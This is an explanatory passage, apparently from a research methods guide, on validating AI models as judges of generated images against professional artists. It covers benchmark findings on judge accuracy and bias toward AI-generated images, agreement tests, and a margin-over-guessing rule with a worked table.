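An AI judge that ranks pictures well may still be poor at explaining what is wrong with them. For *AUV-Bench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) spoiled web pages in known ways, for example by upsetting the spacing or colours. Each AI model had to pick out the spoiled version, name every type of fault and mark where each one was. The best of 12 models got all of this right in only 24.7% of cases, although frontier models agreed moderately well with professional designers when scoring whole pages. The test is strict, since one missed region counts as a failure. Still, a researcher who needs a list of repairs shouldn't assume that a model can write one just because its overall scores match the artists'.

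AI judges do better on questions with definite answers. Zhao and colleagues had image specialists write thousands of such questions about pictures, then gave a sample to 23 AI models and five other experts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about eight percentage points higher than the best of the five experts. Most models scored only around 60%, so the choice of model matters here too.

AI judges can also be swayed by polish. Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, asked 255 people and GPT-4o to rate the creativity of drawings by artists, non-artists and an image generator. People rated the artists' drawings highest. GPT-4o scored everything higher than people did, and its scores showed no significant overall difference between human and AI drawings. Newer models have a similar bias. Every model tested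 in *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) was more lenient than people towards AI-generated images and harsher towards hand-drawn sketches, even though the instructions asked about the originality of the idea.

AI judges are therefore a poor way to save money when comparing human and AI work. Their bias could also distort a comparison between generators if one has a glossy style and another makes rougher pictures with better ideas.

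### Testing a judge before handing work over

Testing a cheaper judge also costs money, so it makes sense only if plenty of judging will remain afterwards. In the 2023 metaphor study, a good test might have used all 100 metaphors, leaving none for the cheaper judge. The method suits studies with thousands of pictures, or developers who repeat the same evaluation with every new version.

To build the professional sample, the researcher draws prompts at random from the main study, and three to five artists independently judge every system's picture for each prompt. The cheaper judge then evaluates the same pictures. Its instructions should be final by then, because adjusting them until its answers match the artists' would make it look better than it is.

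*AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a way to test whether an AI judge can take a person's place when different people have rated different items. The test repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item and replaces one with the AI's. The AI passes if agreement in these mixed groups is lower than in the all-human groups by no more than a small margin. According to the paper, about 100 items are often enough for the test.

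For each criterion, the researcher leaves out one artist at a time and measures how well that artist and the cheaper judge each match the remaining artists. A researcher who plans to use the average of five crowd workers should test that average as the judge. For failure rates, the researcher should report the judge's agreement with the artists separately for pictures the artists accepted and pictures they rejected. Otherwise a judge that rejects nearly everything can look excellent, as the braille notetakers showed.

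Matching human agreement is a low standard when people hardly agree. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), two people rated pairs of comments on photographs, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.43. GPT-5.5's ratings had an average correlation of 0.57 with theirs. A judge can get such a result by rating more consistently than either person, whether or not its ratings are right.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes that an AI model may replace human raters if it does as well as at least half of them, after an allowance for its lower cost. But the graphic designers beat guessing by only ten points, so a judge that guessed at random could pass with an allowance of 12 points.

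It is safer to base the allowance on how far the professionals themselves beat guessing. A researcher might decide in advance that a judge must keep at least 80% of the professionals' margin over guessing, even at the lower end of its 95% interval. The 80% figure is a choice, and a study with closely matched systems may need a higher one. The table applies this rule to the judges above.

| Judge and pictures | Professional's margin over guessing | Judge's margin | Share kept |
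|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1, graphic design | 10 points | 4 points | 42% |
| Model trained on the designers' choices, graphic design | 10 points | 8 points | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, pixel art | 29 points | 21 points | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5, pixel art | 29 points | 25 points | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra, pixel art | 29 points | 28 points | 96% |

GPT-6 Astra would pass, because the lower end of its interval is about 90%. The model trained on the designers' choices would almost certainly fail, because its estimate is right at the threshold and any realistic interval would extend below it. When artists agree as little as those designers did, only a very large sample could show that a cheaper judge is good enough, and it may be simpler to keep paying the artists.

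The judge must also treat the systems evenly. To check this, the researcher compares the average rank each system gets from the judge with the one it gets from the artists, especially for systems made by the same company as the judge. If the judge ranks a system so differently from the artists that the study's conclusion would change, the researcher should not use that judge for the ranking, even if it agrees with the artists on most pairs.

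The results will often be mixed. An AI judge might pass the test for spelling and for whether the requested objects appear, selected crowd workers might pass for obvious defects, and neither might pass for colour harmony or lists of repairs. The researcher can hand over only the criteria on which a cheaper judge passed. Artists should continue to judge a random tenth of the prompts on those criteria, because a new generator may make mistakes that the sample didn't contain. If the AI judge changes, the researcher has to repeat the test and rescore the old pictures before comparing them with new ones, because different models can give different scores. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored the same pixel art about 17 points lower than GPT-6 Astra did.
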